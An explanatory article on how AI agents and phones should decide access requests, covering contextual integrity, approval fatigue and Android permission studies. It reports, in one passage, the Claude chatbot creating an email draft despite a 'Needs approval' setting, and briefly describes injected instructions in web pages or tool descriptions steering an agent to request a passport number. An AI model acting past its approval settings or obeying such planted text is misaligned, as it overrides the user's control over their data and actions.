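# When an AI agent should ask for access and how context should decide

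## What permissions are and how context enters them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a mail account, a browser or a command line. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in details such as a recipient or an amount. Software around the model runs the request and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing the next step. A permission authorises a program or an agent to use a given resource or take a given kind of action. Most people know permissions from their phones, where prompts during use have largely replaced the list that users once accepted when installing an app.

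An agent that can read mail and spend money can do damage, but without that access it is not much use. So something has to allow each request, refuse it or ask the user to decide.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent booking a flight. The agent works out that it needs a travel reservation tool, finds the user's name and date of birth in its stored memory, and pays by credit card. Suppose the flight is international, and the agent also needs the user's passport number and access to their calendar to find free dates. The risks are quite different. Opening the calendar exposes every appointment, though the agent only has to find one free week. Sending the passport number gives an outside company something the user cannot easily change, and charging the card spends the user's money.

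An agent can also have an item without being free to send it on. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary tool permissions settle whether an agent may call a tool, but not which of the values it holds may go into the call. A user who agrees that the agent may use the booking tool has not yet said whether it may share their passport number. But permissions can cover less than a whole tool or account. With *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, a user can type a sentence granting access to the calendar for July only, and the software turns it into a formal permission that the user can check and edit.

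### Ways to decide a request

There are roughly six ways to settle whether the booking agent gets what it needs.

- At installation: the user accepts a list (calendar, stored documents, payment) before using the agent at all, usually as all or nothing. This is an install-time permission.
- On first use: the agent stops the first time it needs the calendar, the user answers, and the system reuses that answer from then on.
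- At every action: the user approves or rejects each tool call as it comes up. Like asking on first use, this is a runtime permission, meaning one that the system requests while the program is running.
- By a standing rule: someone sets an instruction in advance, such as "never send my passport number to anyone except an airline" or "ask before spending".
- By permission prediction: a model estimates what this user would answer if asked, typically from the user's past answers and those of similar people, and the system acts on the estimate.
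- By model review: a second model judges whether the proposed action is safe and authorised, in place of the user's approval.

In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, a standing rule can allow a tool, deny it, or make the program ask the user first. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the program enforces them, not the model. A user's prompt can therefore change what the model attempts but not what the program permits. With an ask rule, the user still has to decide each time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examines this with rules that people without a software background write about everyday consequences: spending, sending, deleting, and access to private information.

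Real products mix these methods. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 of them as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval during the task, and 14 accepted written policies. The survey reported that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Model review has spread since then. Claude Code's auto mode first applies the deny and ask rules, then passes tool calls to a classifier that blocks irreversible or destructive actions and those aimed outside the user's environment, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, according to its announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Google Cloud's platform for business agents has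 a similar check, which compares proposed tool calls with the user's intent and with plain-language rules, as UMass Amherst reports.

Users cannot always tell which method they are getting. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though they had set it to "Needs approval". They found no way to prevent this except by disabling the tool.

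Permission prediction and model review are easy to confuse because in both a model answers without asking the user. Prediction estimates what the user would say, while review judges whether the action is safe and whether the user's task authorised it. The two can give opposite answers. Participants in Wu and colleagues' user study withheld passport information in 54% of requests for it, although bookings and identity checks often depend on it. For a user like that, an accurate prediction is "refuse", even when the airline plainly needs the number. A reviewing model that sees an international booking and the airline's own form would have good reason to allow it. If a user says yes to everything and an agent is about to send the number to a hotel comparison site, an accurate prediction is "allow", but a competent review would block it.

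Learning from past answers can also mislead a system about what the user wants. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permission requests of coding agents. They conclude that permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, since the approvals may reflect fatigue, and should separate what an agent may do from what the user intended. If a user mostly approved requests out of fatigue, even a perfect predictor will reproduce those approvals. Review avoids this problem, but someone must then define "safe and authorised", and the user may disagree with the definition.

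### Contextual integrity

A person or system deciding whether to grant access needs a description of the situation, not just the type of data requested, such as a passport number. Much of the research on agents bases this description on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she argues that privacy is preserved when information flows according to the legitimate norms of its context, such as healthcare, education or commerce. The theory does not favour secrecy. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor loses no privacy, because information should flow that way in healthcare.

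A norm of this kind has five parameters, and so does any flow that one wants to check against it:

- the sender, who passes the information on;
- the recipient, who gets it;
- the data subject, whom it is about;
- the information type, meaning what sort of information it is;
- the transmission principle, the condition under which it flows.

Nissenbaum's examples of transmission principles include consent, notice, confidence, legal requirement and sale. Consent is therefore only one of many possible conditions on a flow of information. A permission prompt can collect only consent, so clicking "allow" does not fix a flow that is wrong for some other reason.

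For the flight, the agent is the sender, acting for the traveller. The airline is the recipient, the traveller is the data subject, and the information type is a passport number. The transmission principle is something like "in confidence, because this route requires it". Few people would object to that flow. In the table, only one of these five parameters changes at a time.

| Parameter | Original value | Changed value | Why the flow no longer fits |
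|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The traveller's agent | An agent of the traveller's employer | The employer holds the number for staff records, not for private holidays |
| Recipient | The airline | A hotel comparison site | The site can show prices without it |
| Data subject | The traveller | A colleague whose passport scan is in the same mailbox | The colleague is not on this trip |
| Information type | Passport number | Medical history | An ordinary ticket does not require it |
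| Transmission principle | In confidence, because the route requires it | In return for a discount, with a right to resell it | The traveller supplied the number to fly, not to trade |

Wu and colleagues mention a subtler case, in which a faulty or malicious booking tool directs the agent to include a passport number for a domestic flight. The sender, recipient, subject and information type are the same as before. Only the condition is unmet, because this route does not require the number. A standing rule that lets airlines have passport numbers would still allow the disclosure.

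*Capable but Careless* (2026) uses the same exercise to test agents that operate a computer through its screen. Some of its scenarios place forbidden items next to the ones the task calls for, such as neighbouring calendar entries. Others give a vague instruction ("summarise my list") and check whether the agent hands over everything it can see. Others keep the content fixed and change the recipient. In the flight example, an agent would get the information type wrong if it told the airline's chat assistant which dates are free and added that the traveller has a hospital appointment on the Tuesday.

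Nissenbaum insists on specifying all five parameters because people fill gaps differently. A phone-style prompt such as "Allow the booking tool to use your passport number?" specifies only the recipient and the information type, so users have to guess the rest. She accepts leaving a parameter out when the setting makes its value clear, as in a hospital, where the data subject is usually the patient. A booking agent cannot safely assume that the data subject is the user, because people also book for their families. Nissenbaum has become increasingly persuaded that the theory may need another parameter for how the recipient uses the information.

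*Privacy in Context*, by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, sets out a procedure in which a flow may conform to the norms, breach one, or be covered by none. If it conforms, the analysis ends. A breach is only an apparent violation, and both a breach and a gap call for a further look at who gains and loses, at moral and political principles, and at the purposes of the context. Agents will probably produce many gaps. A human travel agent bargaining over fares with an airline would know not to mention that the traveller has to be there by Monday. It is much less clear that a settled norm exists when the traveller's software agent bargains with the airline's.

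Apart from disputes over whether research on language models applies it properly, the theory also has limits as a basis for permissions. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the theory evaluates a flow against an established norm but does not determine what the norm should be. A norm also differs from a personal preference. Michael and Roesner imagine a product with a built-in rule that sends passport details only to recognised airlines. Most people would call the rule sensible, but it fails both a user who books through a specialist travel service and a user who never wants to share their passport number.

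The other limit is that information flows are only part of what agents do. Sending a card number is a flow, but charging the card or cancelling a booking is an action. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) apply the idea of context to actions. They argue that whether deleting an email is appropriate depends on what the email contains, whether the goal is to clear out rubbish or erase sensitive messages, and whether the account is for work or personal use.

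### Wrong grants, wrong refusals and coverage

A wrong grant allows something the user would have refused, and a wrong refusal blocks something the user would have allowed. Coverage is the share of requests that a system decides without asking the user. The invented counts below are for a system that handles 100 requests from a booking agent.

| | User would allow | User would refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
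| System allows | 46 | 6 (wrong grants) | 52 |
| System refuses | 4 (wrong refusals) | 24 | 28 |
| System asks the user | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The system decided 80 of the 100 requests and asked the user about the other 20, so its coverage is 80%. It was right in 70 of the 80, an accuracy of 87.5%. Six of its errors were wrong grants, which make up 7.5% of its decisions, about 12% of the requests it allowed, and 20% of the decided requests that the user would have refused. The last figure matters most to someone who wants their refusals respected. A system that allowed every request would have full coverage and never bother the user, but it would be right 62 times out of 100, with 38 wrong grants.

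The two errors rarely do equal harm. After a wrong refusal, the booking stalls and the user steps in, perhaps losing a cheap fare. After a wrong grant, the passport number has been shared and can't be taken back. A system can guard against both by acting only when its confidence is above a threshold and asking the user otherwise. But as Wu and colleagues note, lower coverage, meaning the system decides fewer cases itself, leaves more decisions for the user to make by hand. An error rate is therefore of little use unless coverage is reported with it.

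A 5% error rate also means different things depending on the standard used to judge errors. The definitions above use the user's own answer, which suits permission prediction. Thornton and colleagues count a similar pair of errors, "privacy violations" and "over-blocks", against a written policy. Studies of model review need a judgment of which actions were dangerous or unauthorised.

### Why agents strain the older schemes

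Install-time permission depends on someone being able to list the necessary resources before the work starts. Wu and colleagues argue that this mostly fails for agents, because an agent's behaviour is determined as it runs. The booking agent may begin with dates and a card, then find that the cheapest route passes through a country that requires a transit visa. It now needs the visa record from the user's cloud storage. A list written in advance would have covered this only if it granted access to nearly everything. Wu and colleagues still see a use for install-time permission where an agent connects to an outside account.

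Better rules written in advance help, but they cannot account for every context. Wang and colleagues give the example of deleting all temporary files in a project folder. Whether that is safe depends on how the project uses the files, which a list of forbidden commands cannot capture. An agent's requests also don't always arise from the user's task. A phone app's requests come from its developer's code, but an agent can pick up instructions from a web page or tool description it reads while working. A stranger could use such text to make the agent ask for a passport number.

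Asking during the task handles unexpected needs better, but it leads to more questions. A phone app typically needs a handful of resources, while an agent booking one plane ticket may need a name, a date of birth, a calendar, a passport number, a card, a billing address and a frequent-flyer number. Coding involves even more questions. Wang and colleagues write that a single request to restructure a login module can set off dozens of approval prompts in Claude Code.

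The result is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows repeated approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes people clicking "approve" until they stop looking closely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines how agents handle files, traces 80 of the 290 reports it analysed to automatic approval. Some users had turned the prompts off because they would otherwise have faced hundreds per session. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

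*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) offers more direct evidence of declining attention, from people who review code that agents have written. Their approvals rose over time while they commented 28% less. The study cannot rule out that some of this change was earned trust in a good tool. But trust alone would explain more approvals, not less careful inspection, and the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments. Reviewing code is not the same as answering a permission prompt, but if anything people are likely to take less care over a prompt, because answering it takes a single click.

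Asking on first use reduces the number of questions by reusing old answers, even when the context has changed. Michael and Roesner criticise two proposed systems that assume one decision holds for all future circumstances. Both update their policies from the user's choices and give the user no way to prevent or undo the update. A traveller who approved sharing a passport number for an international ticket has not said whether to share it for next month's domestic flight, but the booking tool will look exactly the same.

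## How phones moved from a list at installation to questions during use

At first, Android settled permissions before an app ran. The developer listed what the app needed in a file that came with it, and the Android Market, now Google Play, displayed that list on the last page before installation. Each entry had a category in large type ("Services that cost you money"), a smaller label ("Directly call phone numbers") and a longer explanation that opened only if the user tapped it. The user could only accept the whole list or cancel, so they couldn't install a game but deny it access to the address book.

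Early iOS asked users for permission while an app was running, but for very few things. In *How to Ask For Permission*, Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012) counted two permissions in iOS prompts, location and notifications, and 124 in Android's installation warnings. Apple also reviewed apps before listing them. Google didn't at the time, so Android depended much more on users reading the list shown at installation.

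### What people did with the list

Most Android users ignored the list of permissions shown at installation. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users through advertisements inside apps, then watched 25 people in the San Francisco area install apps on their own phones. Those 25 thought the interview was about how they choose apps. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed something. In the interviews, the researchers could assess the attention of 24 people, and 4 of them (17%) looked at the permissions. Ten more knew the list existed, including three who said they used to read it but had stopped. The other ten (42%) had never noticed it. A sample of 24 leaves a wide margin of error, but the survey recruited people in a different way and found nearly the same percentage.

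Few people understood the warnings either. Each survey respondent saw three of them, drawn from a pool of 11, and chose what each one allowed. Only 8 of 302 got all three right. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, though about half the answers contained at least one correct option. Many respondents thought permissions allowed more than they did. Asked about an app that could place phone calls, 35% knew it could make calls, but nearly as many (32%) thought it could charge their credit card, probably because the heading mentioned services that cost money.

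The interviewers also asked participants whether an app they already used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. To rule this out, participants had to know that texting has its own permission and notice that the app lacked it. Several assumed that internet access or the "Phone calls" category included texting.

In the survey, 57% of respondents claimed to have turned down an app because of its permissions. Five of the 25 interviewees could describe such a case, and two of those five could explain almost none of the permissions of an app on their own phone. Only two interviewees had read permissions, understood them reasonably well and acted on them.

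Even someone who read the list carefully could be misled, because many apps asked for more access than they used. An automated check of 940 apps from that period found that about a third declared permissions their code didn't need, sometimes because Google's documentation was too sparse for developers to tell which ones were necessary.

### A decision tree for asking

*How to Ask For Permission* proposes choosing the method separately for each permission. The reasoning starts from approval fatigue, which carries over from one warning to similar ones. So a platform should ask only where the harm could be serious, and should avoid interrupting people where it can. Felt and colleagues turn this into five questions, taken in order:

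1. Can the user undo the action with little effort? If so, grant the permission automatically.
2. If an app abused it, would that be merely annoying? If so, grant it automatically.
3. Did the user start the request? If so, use a trusted control.
4. Can the user alter the action, for example by choosing some photos and not others? If so, use a trusted control.
5. Does the action have to work without the user's immediate approval? If not, show a runtime prompt. If it does, ask at installation.

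A trusted control is a part of the screen that the operating system draws and the app cannot imitate or press. By using it, the user performs the task and grants the access in one step. For example, someone who picks two photos in the system's photo chooser gives the app those two photos without seeing a permission request. Other examples are a send button that the system supplies and a review screen where the user can correct a calendar entry before the app adds it.

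How an app should ask for location depends on what it uses the location for. Nobody can take a location back once an app has it, and misuse can be much worse than annoying, so the first two questions don't determine how to ask. If the user taps a button to find the nearest pharmacy, a trusted control is appropriate. If a shopping app uses the location when it opens to pick regional prices, it should show a runtime prompt. A find-my-phone app needs approval in advance because it has to work when the owner isn't holding the phone.

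A text message can't be undone either, and malware at the time made money by sending texts to premium-rate numbers. If the user writes the message, the system can supply the send button. If the app writes it, a review screen lets the user change the wording or recipient before sending, as iOS already did. An app that answers texts automatically while someone is driving would need approval at installation.

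Internet access fits the tree badly. An app can't recall data it has sent, and the data may be sensitive. Apps usually connect without the user starting or editing anything, when nobody is there to approve. The tree therefore leads to a warning at installation, which Felt and colleagues recommend only as a last resort. But most apps go online, so most would carry the warning and people would learn to ignore it. Android now grants internet access without asking. Connecting is mostly harmless in itself. The harm depends on what the app sends and to whom, which a permission to use the network doesn't control.

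Felt and colleagues sorted 83 smartphone permissions by how a phone should grant them. They found that the phone could grant 55% automatically and handle 23% with trusted controls, which left 16% for runtime prompts and 6% for installation. They then worked through 20 popular free iPhone apps by hand and found that a user would see, on average, one prompt for every four apps. This shows that the design would rarely prompt users, but they didn't test whether people would make better decisions with it.

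They also warned against offering developers two routes to the same resource. Android already had a trusted way to send texts alongside the ordinary permission, but developers often chose the permission, sometimes because they preferred their own design or didn't know about the alternative. If both routes must exist, the platform should make the worse one burdensome for developers.

### Android 6 and later

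In October 2015, Android 6 replaced the list with runtime prompts for permissions that Google classes as dangerous, such as camera, microphone, location and contacts. Users could now refuse one permission and keep the app, and change their answer later in the settings. *Android Permissions* had advised against letting users decide on individual permissions until they understood the warnings better, arguing that it would add complexity without adding control. Developers decide when to show the prompt and whether to explain it (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021, *Explanation Beats Context*). Google did not require new apps and updates to use the scheme until late 2018.

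The new prompts appeared the first time an app tried to use a permission, an approach already criticised in a 36-person field study. Users who grant one permission may also not be asked about similar ones, because Android puts them in groups. For example, Android 17, the 2026 version, adds a permission for reaching other devices on the home network, but users who have already granted another permission in the same group get no new prompt, according to *Verhaltensänderungen*, Google's Android Developers notes on what changed.

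Later versions of Android let people grant narrower access. Android 10 let them allow location access only while they were using the app. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) recorded the permission decisions of 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, on their own phones, for 30 days each. Two thirds of the location grants on Android 10 allowed access only while the app was in use. For 24% of all grants, people said they would have preferred to give the permission temporarily. Android 11 added one-time grants for location, microphone and camera, and began withdrawing permissions from apps that their users hadn't opened for months. Apple made similar changes, adding prompts for contacts, calendars and photos in iOS 6, one-time location access in iOS 13, and sharing of selected photos in iOS 14.

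Pickers go further, because the app receives only the item that the user chooses. Since May 2025, an Android app on Google Play may request access to the whole photo library only if a picker can't support its main function, and its developer has to explain why. Android 17 adds a similar picker for contacts and a location button for one-off uses. *Boosting user privacy and business protection with updated Play policies* (Manuel, 2026) describes the button as a single tap in place of a permission dialog. Developers can change its colours, size and shape and choose from fixed labels, but they can't remove the location icon (Help Net Security, *Android 17 tweaks location privacy with one-time access*). The button is close to the trusted control that Felt and colleagues described 14 years earlier.

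The rules that push developers towards these tools are not yet in force. Google first set October 28, 2026 as the deadline for the contacts rule, but its current policy page, *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information*, gives January 27, 2027 for both contacts and location. Apps that want broader access will have to justify it, which makes that access harder to get, much as Felt and colleagues advised. *Android is locking down permissions to keep apps from messing with your contacts* (Schenck, 2026) reports that an app with permission to change contacts can still change every one of them, and that Google plans to separate single edits from bulk ones.

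Google no longer leaves access to text messages up to the user alone. An app generally has to be the phone's default messaging app or assistant before it may ask for access. Even with permission, most apps on Android 17 no longer get immediate access to one-time passwords that arrive by text, according to Android Developers.

### Whether the prompts improved decisions

People do use the option to refuse. Participants in Cao and colleagues' study denied 16.7% of requests, close to the 16% in an earlier American study, *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017). Their reasons were mostly about what the app was for. They granted access because they wanted a feature (37% of grants) or thought the app wouldn't work otherwise (25%). They refused because they could change their mind later (27% of denials), didn't use the feature (25%) or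 thought the app shouldn't need the access (23%). Wanting the prompt to go away was a less common reason, though people may be reluctant to admit it.

The same study gives a good reason to ask late. At installation, participants were poor at guessing what an app would request, and most of the requests they expected never came. By the time the prompt appeared, they had expected 72% of requests. They denied 12.2% of the requests they expected and 26.9% of those they didn't. The gap in denial rates was only about four percentage points when Cao and colleagues used the expectations people had stated at installation. Some of the larger gap may be hindsight, though, because the survey asked about expectations just after the decision, and people who had refused a request may have been more likely to say they hadn't expected it.

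People denied 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those without, but the first figure leaves out some refusals. Some apps show their own explanation first and never bring up Android's prompt if the user taps "Not now", so the refusal isn't counted. Cao and colleagues found 540 such refusals, compared with about 1,800 explanations that did lead to a recorded decision. By a rough calculation, including them would raise the denial rate for explained requests above 25%, higher than for unexplained ones. Cao and colleagues didn't adjust the rates because the practice affected only 15% of apps, but those apps supplied all the explained requests.

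Elbitar and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment. They made four versions of each of 30 mock apps, so that the same request came either at launch or in context, when the user reached the feature, and either with or without a reason. The 473 participants granted 74% of requests made at launch without a reason and 92% of those made in context with one. Giving a reason multiplied the odds of a grant by about 2.7, and asking in context multiplied them by about 1.5. People who saw a reason also felt better informed, especially at launch. Timing affected how informed they felt only when there was no reason. Neither timing nor a reason made them feel more in control.

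Developers benefit when users grant more requests, but users benefit only if they would stand by the extra grants. The experiment can't show whether they would, because its mock apps put nobody's real data at risk and the researchers chose plausible purposes for each request. Explanations in real apps are worse than those in the experiment. Among the 2,569 requests that Elbitar and colleagues found in actual apps, 16% came with a reason, and only about half of those reasons told the user anything beyond that the app needed access. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 apps in which a significant proportion of the explanations gave the wrong purpose. Users are also poorly placed to discount a developer's claim, since 37% of the experiment's participants thought the explanation came from the operating system.

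Runtime prompts probably helped, mainly because people know more about an app once they are using it. The evidence that the prompts reduced wrong grants is indirect, since neither study compared them with the installation list.

Under Google Play's policy, developers should request access in context and step by step, ask again before using data for a new purpose, and offer an alternative after a refusal, such as typing in a phone number. Google separately advises developers to ask at launch for permissions the app can't work without, ask in context for the rest, and explain the unclear ones. Elbitar and colleagues recommend giving a reason every time, because developers can't reliably tell what will be unclear to someone else. They also found that differences between users accounted for 49% of the variation in decisions, so no single way of asking will suit everyone.

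### Which lessons carry over to agents

The first two questions in the decision tree apply to an agent almost unchanged. It can move a calendar entry without asking if the user can see the change and reverse it, but nobody can undo sending a passport number. The review screen may suit agents even better than it suits apps. An agent can fill in the whole booking, then let the user correct the dates before tapping to confirm.

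Access through the user's own action is harder to preserve with agents, because a picker needs somebody there to pick, and people often use agents so that they don't have to be. Google's *Understanding restricted permissions with minimum scope alternatives* already lists "AI-driven agents" among the uses that may justify access to the full address book, with commands such as "Send an email to" as the example. An agent told to email a colleague has to find the address, but the phone could do the search itself and give the agent only the match. Google is stricter about control of the screen. Its policy bars apps that plan and carry out actions autonomously from requesting Android's accessibility interface, which lets an app read and operate other apps.

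Sorting permissions depends much more on apps having few, fixed resources. Felt and colleagues could go through 83 permissions by hand, and survey 3,115 people about which ones worried them, because the list was short and each entry covered a fairly narrow kind of action. An agent's command line can rename a file or wipe a disk, and its mail tool can confirm a dinner or send out a medical record. The same tool can therefore end up on any branch of the tree, so the five questions have to be answered for each action. Google's requirement that access serve an app's main function is also hard to apply to a general agent, whose function is whatever the user asks for next.

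An agent's stated reasons for requesting access deserve more suspicion than an app's. A developer writes an app's explanation in advance, so a store can check it. An agent would write a new explanation for each request, and a plausible one could lead the user to approve a request that came from a web page rather than from the user's task.

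## The field studies that let a model decide when a phone should ask

Android's runtime prompts follow a scheme called ask on first use, which works only if people would give the same answer to later requests. Primal Wijesekera of the University of British Columbia and colleagues, several of them at Berkeley, tested this in three field studies between 2014 and 2017. They first measured how often apps use sensitive data and which uses people object to. They then trained a model to predict people's answers, and finally ran the model on working phones, where it could refuse requests.

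### How often apps use sensitive data

For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people phones running a modified version of Android to use as their main phones for a week. The recruitment ad didn't mention privacy. The phones recorded each time an app used a permission and whether the participant had any sign that the app was running. At the time, Android granted permissions when an app was installed, so nobody saw a prompt during the week.

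The phones logged 27 million requests, more than 100,000 per person per day. Many were harmless, such as checks for an internet connection. The researchers counted an app as visible if the person was using it or had some other cue that it was running, such as music or a notification. 75% of requests came from apps that weren't visible, and the screen was off for 60% of all requests. Android showed an icon when an app was using GPS, but the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests because apps mostly worked out the location from phone masts and nearby wifi networks, which didn't trigger it.

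The researchers then looked at 12 permissions for which Felt and colleagues had recommended runtime prompts, including location, text messages and browsing history. They report that apps requested these 213 times an hour per person. This figure seems to cover only requests that exposed data, which made up 5,111 of the 11,598 daily requests. The rest revealed nothing sensitive, because an app can trigger a permission check just by testing whether wifi is on.

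### Which requests people wanted to block

The phones sometimes took a screenshot when an app used one of the 12 permissions. In one case, the participant was playing Solitaire while Spotify, running in the background, scanned for nearby wifi networks, which can reveal a phone's location. In a survey at the end of the week, participants looked at 10 to 15 of their own screenshots, said what they had been doing and guessed what the app was accessing. They then learned what it had accessed, and said whether they had expected this and whether they would have prevented it.

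Participants would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. For about half of the blocked requests, they didn't think the app needed the data for what it was doing. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," one said. For another third, they considered the data too private, whether or not the app needed it. When they were willing to allow a request, it was usually because the app seemed to need the data to work.

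People would have blocked 29% of requests from visible apps and 43% of requests from hidden ones. They were also more likely to block requests they hadn't expected. Their scores on two standard privacy questionnaires didn't predict how much they would block. For requests made while the phone was in use, the type of data didn't help explain people's decisions once the statistical model included the person, the app and its visibility. Individuals differed so much that Wijesekera and colleagues concluded any automatic system would have to adapt to each user.

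The survey may overstate how much people mind. Participants correctly guessed what data was being requested in only 44% of requests from visible apps and 29% from hidden ones, so they were often objecting to something they had just learned about. Someone who learns that a music app scanned for wifi networks during a card game may object more strongly than they would to a routine prompt. But people who didn't know about a request also had no chance to object to it at the time.

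### Why neither asking every time nor asking once works

At 213 requests an hour, counting only those that expose data, a phone that asked every time would interrupt its owner about every 17 seconds. Most requests come while the screen is off, when there may be nobody to answer. Prompting for every request is therefore impractical, even for the few permissions that seem to deserve a prompt.

Ask-on-first-use avoids the interruptions but ignores changes of context. Suppose someone opens Google Maps to drive to an unfamiliar address. Android asks for location access while the map is on the screen, and they agree because Maps can't guide them otherwise. That evening, Maps reads their location again in the background while they play a game. The app and the permission are the same, so Android reuses the earlier answer. Under contextual integrity, the recipient and the information type haven't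 changed, but the person shared their location to get directions and is no longer navigating.

In the first study, when the survey happened to ask someone twice about the same app and permission, the two answers matched only 51% of the time. When the app's visibility was the same both times, they matched 84% of the time. This suggested the simple fix of asking once while an app is visible and once while it is hidden. The researchers estimated that this would have produced an average of 29 prompts in the first week, not counting requests made with the screen off, and far fewer after that.

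### A model trained on one question a day

The second study was larger and longer. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) followed 131 members of a university phone panel for an average of 32 days in early 2016. Once a day, the phone picked a request that an app had just made and asked whether the person would have allowed it. It was more likely to pick frequent requests, but asked at most three times about any combination of app, permission and visibility. The prompts made clear that the answer wouldn't affect the app. People gave 4,224 answers, and 60% were refusals.

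With repeated answers about the same app and permission, the researchers could check how often the first one predicted the rest, which is how often ask on first use would have been right. They also used the answers to train a classifier, a model that learns from examples to sort new cases, here into "allow" and "deny". They started with about 16,000 possible inputs, and the best version of the classifier needed only a few:

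- the permission, such as location or reading text messages;
- whether the requesting app was visible;
- the time of day;
- how often the user had refused this permission to this app at the same visibility;
- how often the user had refused this permission, at the same visibility, while the same app was on the screen (which may not be the app making the request).

The last two inputs let the classifier detect a change of context by comparing the current circumstances with those of earlier answers. It doesn't infer why an app requests the data, which the researchers thought might be impossible to do automatically. Suppose a user has always let Maps have the location while the map was on the screen, but refused both times when it was hidden. For the next hidden request, the refusal rate is 100% instead of zero, so the classifier will probably predict a refusal even though the app and the data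 are the same. The app on the screen can matter too. The researchers suggest that people may be warier of any request while a banking app is open than while they are playing a game.

The classifier also gives a probability for each prediction. In the main test, the researchers counted predictions with a probability above 0.6 as confident and proposed that the phone ask the user about the others. For the typical new user, a model trained only on other people was right about 67% of the time, which is worse than ask on first use. So the researchers started with that shared model and added the new user's own answers, collected the first time each combination of app, permission and visibility came up.

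### What the accuracy figures hide

After 12 such prompts, the classifier's median accuracy was 96.8%, compared with about 85% for ask-on-first-use with the same number of prompts. On average, the classifier needed nine prompts to reach its best performance.

The overall figure combines two very different groups. Wijesekera and colleagues called the 53% of participants who refused either less than 10% or more than 90% of requests Defaulters. They called the other 47% Contextuals, because their answers varied with the app's visibility. In the table, each group's accuracy is the median across its members. The 80% figure for Contextuals is calculated from the study's statement that the classifier made 43% fewer errors for them than ask on first use did.

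| How the phone decides | Everyone | Contextuals | Defaulters | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install-time permission | 25% | 44% | 6% | 0 |
| Ask on first use | 85% | 64% | 93% | 12 |
| Ask on first use, separately for visible and hidden | 83% | 64% | 93% | 16 |
| Classifier | 97% | about 80% | nearly 100% | 12 |

Defaulters are easy to predict because they nearly always give the same answer, and they make up more than half of the sample, so they largely determine the overall median. For people who weigh each request, the classifier was still wrong about one time in five. This was a real improvement on ask-on-first-use, which was wrong more than one time in three, but well short of 97% accuracy.

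The first study's suggested fix, asking separately about visible and hidden apps, took more prompts in this study and was no more accurate. Wijesekera and colleagues also found that first answers given when the app was visible predicted 83% of later ones, compared with 94% when it was hidden, but the difference could easily be chance. Ask on first use did much better in this study, with 85% agreement compared with 51% in the first. This may be partly because the 51% pooled all the repeated answers, while the 85% is a median across people, most of whom rarely changed their minds.

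The researchers also tried to predict decisions without asking the user anything, from habits such as how someone locks their phone and browses the web. This model had a median accuracy of 75%, which they describe as a threefold improvement on install-time permission. But the median participant allowed only 25% of requests, so a phone that refused everything would also have scored 75%. The model was right 56% of the time for Contextuals and 93% for Defaulters, while refusing everything would have been right 56% and 94% of the time. These results are not evidence that the habits revealed much about people's preferences.

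In a version of the classifier that used about 24 prompts per person, wrong grants fell to 4.2% of decisions, from 10% under ask-on-first-use. They still made up slightly more than half of the classifier's errors.

Asking when the model was unsure would do little for the people who were hardest to predict. After 12 prompts, only 10 of the 131 people had any predictions below the confidence threshold, and all 10 were Contextuals. For them, about 18% of predictions were uncertain, and the median accuracy was 60%. Prompting them for 18% of requests would still interrupt them constantly, so the researchers suggest either limiting the prompts and accepting more errors, or going back to ask on first use.

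Even a small error rate also produces many wrong decisions when apps make so many requests. Phones in this study logged a sensitive request about every six seconds, or roughly 14,400 a day. If errors were spread evenly, an error rate of 3.2% would mean about 460 wrong decisions a day. Many would repeat the same mistake about the same app, so correcting one could prevent many others.

### A working version that refused requests

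Participants in the second study lost nothing by refusing, so Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues (2018), in *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, built the classifier into Android and let it act. Their results come from 37 people who used the modified phones for a week in 2017. Each phone started with a model trained on the 131 earlier participants, adapted it using 12 answers from its owner, and then decided requests by itself. The phone still asked up to four questions a day so the researchers could compare its decisions with what the owner wanted.

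Refusing an app's request can make it crash, which would push people to allow everything. The phones mostly avoided this by giving the app harmless data instead. An app that was refused the microphone received a recording of whale song, and one that was refused the contacts saw only the entries it had created itself. The phones didn't generate fake phone numbers or device identifiers, because a fake number might belong to someone else.

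People now refused 24% of the requests they were asked about, compared with 60% in the second study. The researchers attributed the drop to people now being able to lose a feature they wanted by refusing. That probably explains much of it, but the new phones also covered 24 permissions instead of 10, so people weren't answering the same mix of questions.

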